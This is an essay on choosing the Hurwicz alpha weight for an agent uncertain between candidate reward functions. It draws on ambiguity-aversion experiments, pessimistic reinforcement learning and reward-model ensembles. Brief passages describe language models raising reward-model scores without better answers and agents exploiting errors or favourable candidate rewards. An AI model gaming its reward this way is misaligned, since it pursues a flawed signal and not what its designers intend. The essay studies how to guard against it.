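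Alpha behaves like an ordinary probability in one special case. Jaffray and Jeleva consider someone who bets on red from an urn with either a low or a high proportion of red balls. Every bet does worse if the proportion is low, so alpha appears in the best betting rule exactly where a Bayesian would put the probability of the low proportion. Similarly, if all of an agent's policies did worst under one candidate and best under another, the designer could state alpha as the probability of the unfavourable candidate and lose nothing by following Armstrong's advice. The designer can't do this in the happy-videos example, because different policies do worst under different candidates.

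An agent can use probabilities that depend on the option without being confused. Rozen and co-authors (2015) show that ordinary expected-utility preferences, which have a standard description with a single distribution, can also be described with probabilities that depend on an option's possible outcomes. This dependence can be interpreted as optimism or pessimism. A Hurwicz agent with an alpha of 0.6 and three candidate rewards has no single-distribution description. It values a unit bet on each candidate at 0.4, so the values add up to 1.2, but under a single distribution they would add up to 1.

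Armstrong can answer the argument from guarantees by including steep losses in his averages. With equal probabilities, the designer could subtract 9 points whenever a policy's value under a candidate falls below 1. Any policy that incurred this penalty would average less than the routine's 4, so the agent would never choose it, and the floor of 1 would hold without alpha. This method requires the designer to specify a penalty and some minimum probability for every candidate, whereas alpha is a single number and needs no probabilities. But averaging counts a policy's values under all three candidates once the policy clears the floor.

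### Defending an interval

The designer doesn't have to defend an exact alpha, whichever argument she uses. Schubert reports that Strat suggested finding the switch point, the alpha at which the decision changes, instead of first assuming a value. His example is a carnival wheel with ten equal sectors. Four pay $1, two pay $5, two pay $10, one pays $20 and one is hidden. The expected payoff lies between $5.50 and $7.40, depending on the hidden sector. If a turn costs $6, playing is worthwhile when alpha is below about 0.74, so players with alphas of 0.2 and 0.6 would both play.

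For the happy-videos agent, the designer only needs to place alpha between 1/2 and 3/4, which requires two judgements. She has to judge that replacing Help and film with Stage videos isn't worth it, since this would raise the best value by 3 points and lower the worst by 3. The argument from optimisation supports that judgement. She also has to judge that replacing Keep to routine with Help and film is worth it, since this would raise the best value by 3 points and lower the worst by only 1. Here she can point to what would be lost through inaction. If she also wants a floor of 1, the interval narrows to between 2/3 and 3/4. She has to check the interval again whenever the available policies, their values or the scales change.

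Strat thought that a switch point near the middle of the range was a reason to gather more information before deciding. Information can matter more than alpha, as Denœux's investment example shows. At every alpha, an investor who knows nothing about the economy rejects the stock that pays 49, 70 or 2 depending on which of three scenarios occurs. Suppose she then gets evidence that assigns 0.4 of the probability to the first scenario and 0.1 to the third. Another 0.2 belongs to the first or second in unknown proportions, and the remaining 0.3 could belong to any of the three. The stock's expected payoff now lies between 30.2 and 54.8. Both bounds are higher than the corresponding bounds for every other stock, so she buys it at every alpha.

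## Taking alpha from the people the agent serves

The designer could measure how the agent's users respond to ambiguity and give the agent the same alpha, rather than rely on her own judgement. Financial advisers do something similar when they ask how much risk a client will accept. The axioms don't determine alpha, and if the agent acts for other people, their attitude to ambiguity arguably matters more than the designer's. But this works only if people have a fairly stable, measurable alpha, and if an alpha measured with bets still applies to an agent that is unsure which reward is right.

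### Ellsberg's urns

The evidence starts with Ellsberg's thought experiments in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). For the urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are each black or yellow, Ellsberg reported that people commonly prefer a $100 bet on red to the same bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Adding yellow to both bets reverses the preference, so no single set of probabilities for the three colours can explain both choices.

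The Hurwicz rule can't explain these choices either if a person applies it directly to the payoffs. All four bets pay $100 at best and nothing at worst, so she would be indifferent between them. Alpha-maxmin explains the choices if the prior set contains every division of the 60 balls. The chance of winning on black then lies between 0 and 2/3, and the bet scores (1 − α) × 2/3 of the prize. That is less than the 1/3 for red whenever alpha is above 1/2, and the other preference holds for the same values of alpha.

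Ellsberg proposed a different rule, which takes a weighted average of an option's expected value under the person's best estimate of the probabilities and its lowest reasonable expected value. The weight on the best estimate, ρ, is the person's confidence in it. If that estimate lies in the middle of the range, the rule is the same as alpha-maxmin with α = 1 − ρ/2. In his example ρ is 1/4, so alpha is 7/8. After the person sees a sample of balls, ρ rises to 3/4 and alpha falls to 5/8. Under this rule, the weight on the worst case depends on what a person knows, so the designer can't measure it with one urn and use it everywhere. An economist who prefers a constant alpha can describe the same change as a narrower prior set.

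Ellsberg also provides the best argument for copying human attitudes. He reported that a number of sophisticated, reasonable people, including Leonard Savage, who had proposed the axioms, kept their choices after thinking about the axioms they were violating. Ellsberg calls such people conservative rather than pessimistic because they choose to act as though the worst were somewhat more likely than they think it is. A designer has more reason to copy a considered policy like this than to copy a mistake. However, Ellsberg's evidence came from informal questioning, and he called for controlled experiments.

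### Turning an attitude into a number

A *matching probability* is the known chance of winning that a person considers as good as an ambiguous bet. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models*, measured it using the answers of 2,991 people from a representative internet survey of Americans. Respondents could win $15 by drawing a purple ball. They chose between a box with 50 purple and 50 orange balls and a box with the same two colours in unknown proportion. The survey then lowered the first box's chance of winning to 25% for people who had chosen it, and raised it to 75% for people who had chosen the second. Up to four rounds of such questions brought each respondent close to indifference between the boxes.

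The average matching probability was 48.2%. For someone who treats the two colours alike, any alpha from 0.518 to 1 fits this average, with a different set of priors for each alpha.

To separate alpha from the prior set, Dimmock and colleagues added bets on a box with ten colours and assumed a neo-additive prior set whose reference distribution gives every colour the same probability. If δ is the degree of distrust in that distribution and π is the reference chance of winning, the actual chance lies between (1 − δ)π and (1 − δ)π + δ. The matching probability is then

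m = (1 − δ)π + (1 − α)δ

Both boxes pay the same $15, so the person's attitude to ordinary risk cancels out. If we plot m against π, the line has slope 1 − δ and intercept (1 − α)δ. The fitted slope was 0.596 and the intercept was 0.177, which gives δ = 0.40 and α = 0.56.

| Bet | Reference chance | Average matching probability | Preferred the known box | Preferred the unknown box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
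| Win on one colour of ten | 10% | 24.1% | 18.5% | 60.0% |
| Win on one colour of two | 50% | 48.2% | 52.4% | 37.7% |
| Win on nine colours of ten | 90% | 71.0% | 57.7% | 29.5% |
| Lose on one colour of two (hypothetical) | 50% | 48.6% | 33.6% | 39.6% |

The result depends less on the neo-additive shape than on the assumptions that people treat the colours alike and apply the same alpha to both ten-colour bets, one on purple and one against it. If one person gave the average answers for both bets, her lowest and highest probabilities for purple would have to add up to about 0.53. If she also treated the colours alike, the lowest would have to be between 0 and 0.1, because ten colours can't all have a probability above 0.1. Only alphas between about 0.55 and 0.57 meet these conditions.

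### Estimates from investment choices

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment*, asked 154 students and staff at Berkeley to make 50 investment choices each. For each choice, participants divided a budget among three accounts at varying prices, and only one account would pay out. One account had a known 1/3 chance of paying out, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown way. Participants could avoid ambiguity by buying equal amounts of the two uncertain accounts. Those with a higher alpha would still do this at larger price differences between the two.

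The average alpha was 0.515 and the median 0.506. A tenth of the estimates were at or below 0.42 and a tenth were at or above 0.63. For 65.6% of the participants, Ahn and colleagues could not reject an alpha of 1/2. About a quarter were significantly averse to ambiguity, a tenth were significantly attracted to it, and nobody had an alpha of 1.

These figures assume that every participant's prior set contained all the ways of dividing the 2/3, and Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that alpha has no separate meaning without an assumption like this. Ravanelli and Svindland (2017), in *Ambiguity sensitive preferences in Ellsberg Frameworks*, point out that the experiment can't separate alpha from the width of the prior set, because only two accounts have unknown chances. For example, a participant with an estimated alpha of 0.71 makes the same choices as someone with an alpha of 1 who puts each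 uncertain account's chance between about 0.19 and 0.47. The differences Ahn and colleagues found may therefore be in what people thought possible, and their finding that nobody was fully pessimistic depends on assuming the widest prior set.

Dimmock and colleagues cite two similar estimates. Potamites and Zhang found an alpha of 0.556 among Chinese investors but didn't measure how much ambiguity the investors perceived. Baillon and co-authors found an alpha of 0.61 and a δ of 0.51 among 64 students judging the returns of an unknown stock. Baillon's team used the same neo-additive prior set but also had to estimate the students' attitudes to risk.

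The averages all lie between 0.51 and 0.61, but they are not directly comparable. If Ahn and colleagues had assumed a set of priors 40% as wide, their average would have been about 0.54.

An experimenter can also fix the prior set by telling people what is in it. *Assessing Multiple Prior Models of Behaviour under Ambiguity* stated the probabilities of the possibilities. The experimenter then doesn't have to guess the prior set, but stating the probabilities may also remove the ambiguity. Ahn and colleagues did not tell their participants how the computer picked the unknown chances, because the choices would then have involved only known risks. Abdellaoui and colleagues' urns avoid this problem because participants are told the range of possible values but not how likely each value is.

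### Does a person have one alpha?

In the American survey, most people preferred the unknown box when one colour of ten would win and the known box when nine would. They seem to have been optimistic about long shots and pessimistic about near-certainties. Dimmock and colleagues can explain both with an alpha of 0.56 because their prior set is lopsided. When the reference chance π is 10%, the set runs from 6% to 46%, so it extends much further above 10% than below. A person then avoids the unknown box only if her alpha is above 1 − π, or 0.9. A range centred on 10% could not be wider than 0 to 20%, so even a complete optimist would have a matching probability of at most 20%, less than the survey average of 24.1%.

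The prior set doesn't explain the difference between gains and losses. When respondents imagined losing $15 on purple, more preferred the unknown box than the known one, and the estimated alpha was 0.46. The estimate assumes that people perceive as much ambiguity about losses as about gains, and nobody stood to lose real money. The difference is still a problem for a designer, because a candidate reward has an arbitrary zero and doesn't show which outcomes people would count as losses.

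The survey offers only modest support for a personal alpha that holds across situations. People who were more averse to ambiguity in one question tended to be more averse in the others, but the correlations ranged from only 0.19 to 0.44. Careless answers may partly explain the weak correlations, since 42% of respondents contradicted an earlier choice when the survey checked. Restricting the analysis to the 1,232 people who passed both checks lowered the average alpha only from 0.56 to 0.55. Averages can be reliable even when individual answers aren't, so the survey is better evidence for a public's alpha than for any one user's.

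Alpha also differed between groups. It was higher among men, college graduates and people who disliked ordinary risk, and lower among older people. College graduates also perceived more ambiguity. Dimmock and colleagues take graduates' higher alpha as a sign that ambiguity aversion is a preference rather than a failure of reasoning. However, alpha was also higher when the survey asked about known risks first, and a designer would have trouble defending an agent whose caution depended on the order of survey questions.

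Some apparent ambiguity aversion may be general pessimism. When Ahn and colleagues also fitted a model that allows people to overweight low payoffs even when the probabilities are known, the share of participants classified as averse to ambiguity fell from 24.7% to 10.4%. A designer who copied alpha from the simpler model might make her agent cautious about ambiguity because its users were pessimistic about lotteries with known probabilities.

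### Paying people to answer honestly

Users may answer carelessly, or exaggerate their caution if they know an agent will act on the answer. Bose and Daripa (2016), in *Eliciting Ambiguous Beliefs Under α-Maxmin Preference*, designed payments under which someone who follows alpha-maxmin does best only by reporting honestly.

To elicit alpha, the organiser asks the person to report it and then draws two probabilities at random, say 0.2 and 0.8. He prepares an ambiguous bet and tells the person only that its chance of winning lies between them. For a person whose alpha is 0.6, the bet is as good as a known chance of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. The organiser also draws a random number β between 0 and 1 and prepares a lottery, calculating its known chance of winning by the same formula with β in place of alpha. The person gets the lottery if β is no higher than her reported alpha, and the ambiguous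 bet otherwise.

Suppose β is 0.5, so the lottery has a 0.5 chance of winning. An honest report of 0.6 gets her the lottery, which she prefers. A report of 0.4 would get her the ambiguous bet, which is worth only 0.44 to her. Exaggerating her caution can also leave her worse off. If β is 0.7, a report of 0.8 gets her a lottery with a 0.38 chance of winning instead of the ambiguous bet. She can't gain by lying, because her report decides which prize she receives but doesn't change what either prize is worth.

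The same idea works for the prior set. The person reports her lowest and highest probabilities for an event. The organiser tosses a coin to decide whether to offer a bet on the event or against it, and her report determines whether she gets that bet or a random lottery. Unless her alpha is 1/2, only one range fits the values she places on both bets, so honest reporting is best for her. The coin toss must come before anyone learns whether the event happened, because otherwise the two possible bets could hedge each other. Bose and Daripa combine the procedures by asking for all three numbers at once and choosing at random which procedure to run.

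Human alphas are often close to 1/2, where the method is most sensitive to errors. An error of 0.01 in the combined value of the two bets changes the calculated width of the range by about 0.08 if alpha is 0.56, but by about 0.33 if alpha is 0.515.

The method also assumes that the person accepts the announced range for the prepared bet and applies the same alpha to it as to natural events. The organiser must also eventually be able to check whether the event happened. He can draw a ball and pay the winner of a prepared bet, but he may never learn which candidate reward is right. He could therefore still use prepared bets to measure users' alphas, but he couldn't pay users for honest reports of their priors over the candidates.

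### From bets to goals

Ahn and colleagues' estimates are the closest match for a Hurwicz agent because both assume the widest set of priors. On the original scale, the happy-videos agent switches from staging videos to helping and filming at α = 1/2. The median participant had an α of 0.506, and more than a quarter were below 1/2. Copying the median would make the agent help and film by a tiny margin, while copying any participant below 1/2 would make it stage videos. Even with 50 choices per participant, the experiment couldn't distinguish most participants' α from 1/2.

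The American estimates assume a prior set narrower than the set of all distributions. With δ = 0.40 and equal reference probabilities, every prior in the set gives each of the three candidates a probability of at least 0.2, and the agent helps and films whether alpha is 0.56 or 0.46. If the designer copied only alpha and allowed every distribution, the agent would help and film at 0.56 but stage videos at 0.46. She can't simply copy δ as well, because δ describes what people believed about boxes of balls.

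A larger problem is that the same alpha can make an agent cautious with two candidate rewards and reckless with three. Suppose an agent with the American alpha of 0.56 divides its effort between goals, each rewarded by a different candidate. Returns are linear, and every probability distribution over the candidates is allowed. With two goals, the agent splits its effort equally, as it would at any alpha above 1/2. With three, it puts everything into one goal, which scores 0.44, while an even split scores 0.33. The narrower American prior set lowers the single-goal score to about 0.38, which still beats the even split.

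Ravanelli and Svindland find the same threshold for investors. When several assets have unknown chances and equal prices, an investor who considers every distribution possible spreads her money evenly only if alpha is above (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of such assets. The threshold is 2/3 for three assets and 0.9 for ten. Dimmock and colleagues' respondents showed this attraction to long shots, treating a one-in-ten chance as if it were nearly one in four. An agent that copied them would give up a sure 2 points for a policy worth 10 under one of ten candidate rewards and nothing under the rest. This may be harmless in a survey that offers the long shot once, but it is more dangerous in an agent that can search for policies that exploit the easiest candidate.

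Doubt about what one values also differs from doubt about what is in an urn. A person who bets on purple knows that she wants the $15, but an agent with several candidate rewards doesn't know what counts as winning. People might be far more cautious about ruining something they care about than about losing a small prize, or they might be willing to experiment while they work out what they want. Ellsberg's imagined conservative would rely on his best estimate when betting pennies but not when the stakes were important. Even if a person's alpha were the same for every urn, this wouldn't show that it carries over to goals.

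People may also want an agent to be more cautious than they are. Someone who takes a chance for herself can accept responsibility for the result and often stop when things go wrong. She may not want to give an agent the same freedom, especially if it acts for thousands of people at once. Ahn and colleagues and Dimmock and colleagues measured how people bet for themselves, not how they want an agent to bet for them. A designer could ask users for matching probabilities for both kinds of bet. If users give lower ones for the agent's bets, an alpha copied from their own bets would make the agent bolder than they want.

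## Learning systems that set such a weight

A designer who can't take alpha from the agent's users could try several values and keep the one that performs best. Machine-learning researchers have tuned similar weights for more than twenty years, but usually to handle uncertainty about something other than the reward. A learning agent can be uncertain about its reward, its *dynamics* (which state follows an action), or its estimates of how much reward an action will bring. It can correct its estimates and its model of the dynamics by acting and observing the results, but without a reliable reward signal, it can't learn this way which candidate reward the designer intended.

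### Doubts about the learner's own estimates

Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. When an action earns reward r and leads to state s′, the agent moves its estimate towards a target:

r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over the available actions a′)

The estimates contain errors, and the highest one is probably too high. If ten actions are each worth 5 and the estimates range from 4 to 6, the target uses 6 as the value of the next state. The inflated target then raises the estimates for earlier states.

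According to Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Gaskett found in 2003 that extreme pessimism, or assuming the worst, did more harm than good. Gaskett's alternative assumes that at each future step the agent will take the worst action with some fixed probability α and the best action otherwise. The value of the next state is then α times the value of its worst action plus 1 − α times the value of its best, which is Hurwicz's formula applied to the agent's own future actions.

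*Batch-constrained Q-learning*, which Scott Fujimoto, David Meger and Doina Precup published in 2019, mixes two estimates of the same action instead. It learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, so the agent can't try an action to find out whether its estimate is inflated. To compute a target, it goes through four steps:

1. A model trained on the record proposes actions for the next state that resemble the recorded ones.
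2. Two separately trained networks, called critics, estimate the value of each proposal.
3. Each proposal scores α times the lower estimate plus 1 − α times the higher.
4. The highest score goes into the target.

Fujimoto and his co-authors set α, the weight on the lower estimate, to 0.75. If the critics estimate an action's value at 4 and 8, the action scores 5, whereas the plain average is 6.

For two critics, the score in step 3 equals their average minus (2α − 1) times half the gap between them. Later methods often set that multiplier directly, and it can exceed 1. In *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, Soffair and Katz (2026) subtract a further penalty from the lowest estimate, equal to a weight w times the standard deviation of the critics' estimates. With two critics, the standard deviation is half the gap, so w = 0.2 gives 1.1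 times the lower estimate minus 0.1 times the higher, which is Hurwicz's formula with α = 1.1.

They added the penalty to two established algorithms, TD3 and SAC, and trained each on six simulated movement tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. They repeated each million-step run with five random seeds. All four weights they tried (0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1) improved the average result. The best was 0.2, which raised average returns by 18.5% for TD3 and 18.8% for SAC. Those two figures are probably a little too high, because the same tasks were used both to pick the best weight and to measure its improvement.

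With an alpha above 1, raising the higher estimate lowers the score. That may be sensible when a gap between critics is a sign of error. It would make no sense for candidate rewards, because a policy could lose points for doing better under one candidate and no worse under the others.

Pessimism also discourages an agent from trying things. Nauman and Cygan (2025), in *Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic*, therefore train two action-choosing networks in one agent, a pessimistic one that supplies the targets for learning and an optimistic one that explores. They report faster learning and better final performance on a range of locomotion and manipulation tasks. If one agent does well with two degrees of pessimism at once, each degree is a setting suited to a particular job, and neither can be the agent's attitude to ambiguity in the economists' sense.

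Optimism works for exploration because an agent that tries an overrated action receives less reward than it expected and lowers its estimate. An agent that stages videos because R2 might be right receives no such correction.

### Doubts about the dynamics

Soroush Saghafian's *ambiguous partially observable Markov decision processes* (2018) apply alpha-maxmin to sequential decisions in which the decision-maker can't observe the state directly and isn't sure how it changes. A doctor, for example, may have to infer a patient's condition from imperfect tests without knowing exactly how a treatment will alter it. The decision-maker considers a set of models of the dynamics and takes a weighted average of the worst and best expected values across them, but has no uncertainty about what counts as a good result.

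Beard, Butts and Gu (2023), in *Feeling Optimistic?*, consider earlier frameworks of this kind best suited to problems that someone can define analytically. They built a version for robots that must estimate the dynamics from samples, called *ambiguity attitude graph search*. Their weight sits on the best value, so the alphas below are 1 minus theirs. Before each move, the robot plans as follows:

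1. It simulates many possible journeys from its current state. During this search it always tries the action with the highest optimistic value.
2. It counts how often each action led to each outcome and puts a margin of error around each estimated probability.
3. It assigns the probability that the margins leave unsettled to groups of outcomes, without dividing it within a group.
4. It computes each action's lowest expected value by giving each group's probability to the worst outcome in the group, and its highest by giving it to the best. It passes these bounds back to earlier states.
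5. It takes the action with the highest α × lowest + (1 − α) × highest.

Suppose the samples assign a probability of 0.1 to one outcome and 0.3 to a second, and the remaining 0.6 could be split between them in any way. If the first outcome is worth 10 and the second is worth nothing, the expected value lies between 1 and 7, and the action scores 7 − 6α. Further samples would narrow this range, so the choice of alpha would affect the score less.

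Beard and colleagues tested the planner with 500 simulated samples per move. In a 50 × 50 grid, where the robot had a 10% chance of staying put whenever it tried to move, full pessimism worked best. It roughly matched a standard planner that uses averages, and rewards fell about in proportion as alpha fell. But in a 40 × 40 sailing problem with shifting wind, the fully optimistic planner earned the most over the greatest distances. Even moderately optimistic planners reached the goal reliably, while pessimistic ones mostly followed the wind to avoid small penalties. In a third problem, the robot started near a small reward, with a larger one beyond its ten-step planning horizon. Pessimistic robots stayed near the small reward.

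They attribute this to how reliable the robot's information is. In the grid, a sampled move is likely to recur in reality, so caution is based on reliable evidence. The sailing problem has so many states that the robot almost never meets the same one twice, and its lower bounds are mostly noise. The best alpha therefore depended on the problem, although the robot's task in each was to reach a known goal. They also added an alpha to a rival planner that puts its bounds on values instead of probabilities. In the grid, this addition made hardly any difference because that planner's bounds were already tight.

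### Doubts about the reward

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that are unsure of the reward. The first agent saw handwritten digits and could take eleven actions. Ten of them named a digit and earned 1 point if correct and nothing otherwise. The eleventh always earned 0.25. The experimenters thought of it as asking for help, but nothing told the agent this. They then showed the agent pictures of clothes or letters. A conventional agent, which trusted a single learned reward function, asked for help with fewer than 2% of the clothes.

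The cautious agent starts with an *ensemble*, a collection of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. There were about 2,000, and each learned to predict the reward. They agree about digits and tend to disagree about shoes. The agent then builds its policy with a method called *k-of-N*:

1. Draw N reward functions at random from the ensemble.
2. Evaluate the current policy under each and average the k functions that are worst for it.
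3. For each action, calculate how much better it would have done than the current policy under that average. This is the action's regret.
4. Add the regrets to a running total, and make actions with larger positive totals more likely.
5. Repeat with a new draw. The digit experiments used 100 rounds.

If k equals N, the agent maximises the plain average. If k is small compared with N, it guards against the worst reward functions in the ensemble.

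At the most cautious setting, 1-of-20, the agent asked for help with 29% of the clothes when it needed one policy for all the pictures at once. When it decided on each picture separately, it asked for help with 89% of the clothes and 68% of the letters. Those two rates were 46 and 69 times the conventional agent's. The letters it still tried to name resemble digits, such as o and s. On real digits it asked for help less than 2% of the time, and every policy named at least 96.9% of them correctly.

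The jump from 29% to 89% came from having the agent look for the worst case over many pictures together instead of one at a time. A reward function that is bad for a guess about one shoe may be good for a guess about another, so the disagreements partly cancel over many pictures. A designer who uses alpha must also choose whether to apply it to each decision or to the whole policy. Suppose an agent makes two decisions, worth 0 and 10 under one candidate reward function and 10 and 0 under another. The worst value of the whole policy is 10, but the worst values of the separate decisions add up to 0. An agent that applies alpha to each decision separately is therefore more pessimistic than its alpha suggests.

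The later tasks had no action that was safe in every situation. In one, naming a higher digit brought a larger reward if correct and a larger penalty if wrong, and the cautious agents chose lower digits for unfamiliar pictures. In another, asking for help was useful only when a signal showed that help was available. The cautious agents asked often when it was available and never when it wasn't.

A small driving game comes closest to the problem of candidate rewards. In training, obstacles appeared only beside the road, and hitting one cost points. The training data therefore fit both "collisions are bad" and "collisions are bad off the road". When obstacles appeared on the road, agents that averaged over the ensemble almost always drove at full speed. Cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some networks in the ensemble had extended the penalty to the road. Nobody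 had to write down that candidate reward, but caution would not have helped if no network had extended the penalty.

#### What k-of-N does with three candidates

Suppose the ensemble contains the three happy-videos candidates in equal numbers. With k = 1 and N = 2, the agent scores a policy by the lower of its values under two random draws. On average, this gives a weight of 5/9 to the policy's lowest value, 3/9 to its middle value and 1/9 to its highest, so it is a case of Pettigrew's generalised rule with more weight on lower values. Help and film scores about 4.1, Keep to routine 4 and Stage videos 1.8. With N = 3, Help and film falls to about 3.7, and the agent switches to Keep to routine.

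The k-of-N agent also favours hedges. With 1-of-2, the hedge (0, 5, 5), which the Hurwicz rule penalised, scores 2.2, twice the score of either of the two policies it averages.

The agent's choice still depends on how many similar candidates the ensemble contains. If a near-copy of R2 joins, Help and film drops to about 3.6 under 1-of-2, and the agent keeps to its routine. In a real ensemble, the networks' design and random starting points determine how often each candidate appears, and the designer may have no reason to treat those frequencies as probabilities.

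#### Averages weighted against bad cases

Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, give the designer an explicit weight to set. Their agent starts with a reference distribution based on samples of the uncertain rewards and considers every distribution within some distance of it. Across those distributions, it finds each policy's lowest average and its lowest value at a chosen bad percentile. It then chooses the policy that maximises a weighted average of the two. The rule resembles Ellsberg's own proposal, which also weighed a central estimate against a bad case.

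They prove that widening the set of distributions has the same effect on the percentile term as choosing a stricter percentile when the distribution is known, so here too two different settings can produce the same behaviour. They report that in their experiments the method did better than four others on the average and on the 5th, 10th and 15th percentiles. One of the four, BROIL, by Daniel Brown and colleagues (2020), is closer to the designer's problem. It infers a distribution over reward functions from demonstrations and weights a policy's average value across those functions against its average under the worst of them.

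#### Ensembles of reward models for language models

Developers of language models use ensembles too. They train several reward models on the same human comparisons, have each one score an answer, and combine the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. Thomas Coste and colleagues compared these three methods in 2023. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement, so they could see when the language model was raising its score without giving better answers. The lowest score and the variance penalty nearly eliminated this problem when the system picked the best of many sampled answers, and reduced it under reinforcement learning. Worst-case ensembles are still in use, as in the 2026 method for direct preference optimisation described at the start.

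Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that similar reward models can diverge during training, also found that ensembles help but the language model can still exploit errors that all the members share. This is the case where the intended reward is missing from the set. For example, if every reward model overrates confident-sounding answers, even the lowest score for such an answer will be too high.

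Unlike the lowest score, the variance penalty can make an agent reject a policy because it became better for people. In the happy-videos table, the variance across candidates is 2.7 for Help and film, and with λ = 0.3 the policy scores 4.2, ahead of the routine's 4. If the policy's value under R1 rises from 7 to 13, its mean rises from 5 to 7, but its variance rises to 18.7. Its score falls to 1.4, so the agent abandons it. A developer may accept this if unusually high scores are usually mistakes, but then she is treating the improvement under R1 as a mistake too.

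None of these systems weights a policy's worst value against its best across candidate reward functions. They show that pessimism over learned rewards can produce useful caution, and that the mean and the worst case can lead to very different behaviour. They don't show how much a high value under a single candidate should count, because they count it only as part of the average.

### A control on which candidates count

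Cohen and Hutter's agent takes a pure worst case and adjusts how much that worst case includes. Its uncertainty concerns *world-models*, each of which predicts both what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive. A number β between 0 and 1 sets the degree of pessimism. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates the probability of every world-model by Bayes' rule.
2. It keeps the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds β.
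3. It finds the policy with the highest worst value across the models it has kept.
4. It draws one world-model and one guess about how a mentor behaves, at random according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world.
5. If this beats its own worst value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

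Suppose R1 has probability 0.5, R3 0.3 and R2 0.2. If β is below 0.5, the agent keeps only R1 and chooses Help and film. If β is at least 0.5 but below 0.8, it also keeps R3 and still chooses Help and film, which then has a worst value of 5. If β is 0.8 or higher, it keeps all three and stays with its routine.

Unlike alpha, beta limits the total probability of the models the agent ignores. At β = 0.95, that total is below 5%, so a designer who trusts the probabilities knows roughly how likely the agent is to overlook the truth. Cohen and Hutter prove that, if the true world is among the models, the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and the chance that it calls on the mentor falls towards zero. They also prove that, for a broad class of events, the designer can set β high enough that, with any probability she likes short of certainty, the agent never causes such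 an event before the mentor has. She doesn't have to list the events she fears. However, nobody can run the agent as defined, because the calculations are intractable in general.

A low β can look like optimism, though it isn't. If R2 had a probability of 0.6, an agent with β = 0.5 would keep only R2 and stage videos. The effect of β also depends on how the designer divides up the models. If she splits R1 into five variants with probability 0.1 each, R3 and R2 become the most probable candidates. At β = 0.45 the agent then keeps only those two, instead of only R1, and stays with its routine.

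The larger obstacle is that the designer may have no grounds for the relative probabilities she gives to candidate rewards that fit the training record equally well. The record leaves those probabilities unchanged. Cohen and Hutter's agent, by contrast, receives rewards throughout its life and treats them as correct, so evidence eventually distinguishes between the models that matter.

The table applies each control to the happy-videos agent, assuming it must commit to one of the three policies. The rows that need probabilities use equal ones, except the beta row, which uses 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for R1, R2 and R3. The second row uses the worst value in place of the bad percentile.

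| Control | Stage videos | Help and film | Keep to routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, on worst against best | below 1/2 | 1/2 to 3/4 | above 3/4 |
| Weight on worst against average | never | below 1/2 | above 1/2 |
| Variance penalty λ | never | below 0.375 | above 0.375 |
| 1-of-N | never | N = 1 or 2 | N = 3 or more |
| Beta | never | below 0.8 | 0.8 or above |

Alpha is the only one of these controls that can make the agent stage videos, and the only one that needs no probabilities. At its least pessimistic setting it becomes maximax, while the others move towards an average or towards the most probable candidates. With the near-copy of R2 in the set and all four candidates weighted equally, the second row loses much of its advantage. The agent then stages videos when the weight on the worst value is below 1/4, and helps and films only when that weight is between 1/4 and 1/3.

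### Whether good performance justifies an alpha

Soffair and Katz could rank their weights because the simulator measured how well each agent had done. A designer who tunes alpha for the happy-videos agent also needs a way to score it. If she scores by R1, the agent does best when it helps and films, so she will settle on an alpha between 1/2 and 3/4. If she scores by R2, staging videos earns 10, so she will settle on an alpha below 1/2. The alpha she finds only reflects which reward she chose for scoring, and if she can score behaviour by the intended reward, she can discard the other candidates and doesn't need alpha.

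A designer could choose alpha better by testing it on problems where she knows the intended reward but hides it from the agent. The usual training process would produce the candidate rewards, and she would record how well the agent did on the hidden reward at each alpha. The CoinRun experiment had roughly this form, although its agent averaged over the candidates. Such tests could measure how often a policy that scores very high under its most favorable candidate is exploiting a mistake in that candidate, which axioms and surveys of human attitudes cannot show.

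However, choosing the alpha with the best average result reintroduces probabilities. Suppose all the test problems look like the happy-videos table, and the intended reward is R2 in a fraction q of them and R1 or R3 equally often in the rest. The designer will pick an alpha that leads to Help and film if q is below 5/12, and one that leads to Stage videos if q is higher. An averaging agent with the same probabilities switches at the same point. The tuned alpha therefore encodes q indirectly, and Armstrong would tell her to use q itself.

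If she doesn't trust q, she could judge each alpha by its worst test result. This applies maximin again, to tests instead of candidates, and selects an alpha above 3/4, which makes the agent keep to its routine. A compromise between the average and the worst result would need another weight, which she would also have to justify.

Tuning also favours boldness when disasters are rare. If an optimistic agent ruins something in one problem out of 1,000, a set of 100 test problems has about a 90% chance of containing no such case. The tests would then show only the reward lost through caution, not the disasters it prevents. And an alpha that suits the tests may not suit the next problem, as the reversal between Beard and colleagues' grid and sailing problems shows. They could discover that reversal because they knew the goal in both problems.

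Mohammedalamen and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by not scoring unfamiliar situations. They define no correct reward for a picture of a shoe, for example, and judge the agent by whether its behaviour looks cautious. In familiar situations they can measure how much caution reduces performance, and the effect was small. They leave k and N to the practitioner, since some applications need more caution than others. A designer could test alpha similarly, rejecting values that make the agent useless at familiar tasks and values that let it act confidently in situations she can recognise as strange. She would not need to know the intended reward in the strange situations, but someone would have to be able to tell what caution would look like there.

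She would have to repeat the tests whenever the training changed. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained on only 1% of the digits, lowering k no longer made the agent ask for help. The networks had too little data to learn that asking reliably earned a small reward, so this safe action looked as uncertain as the others. With 10% of the digits, the link between a lower k and more requests for help was stronger than with the full set.

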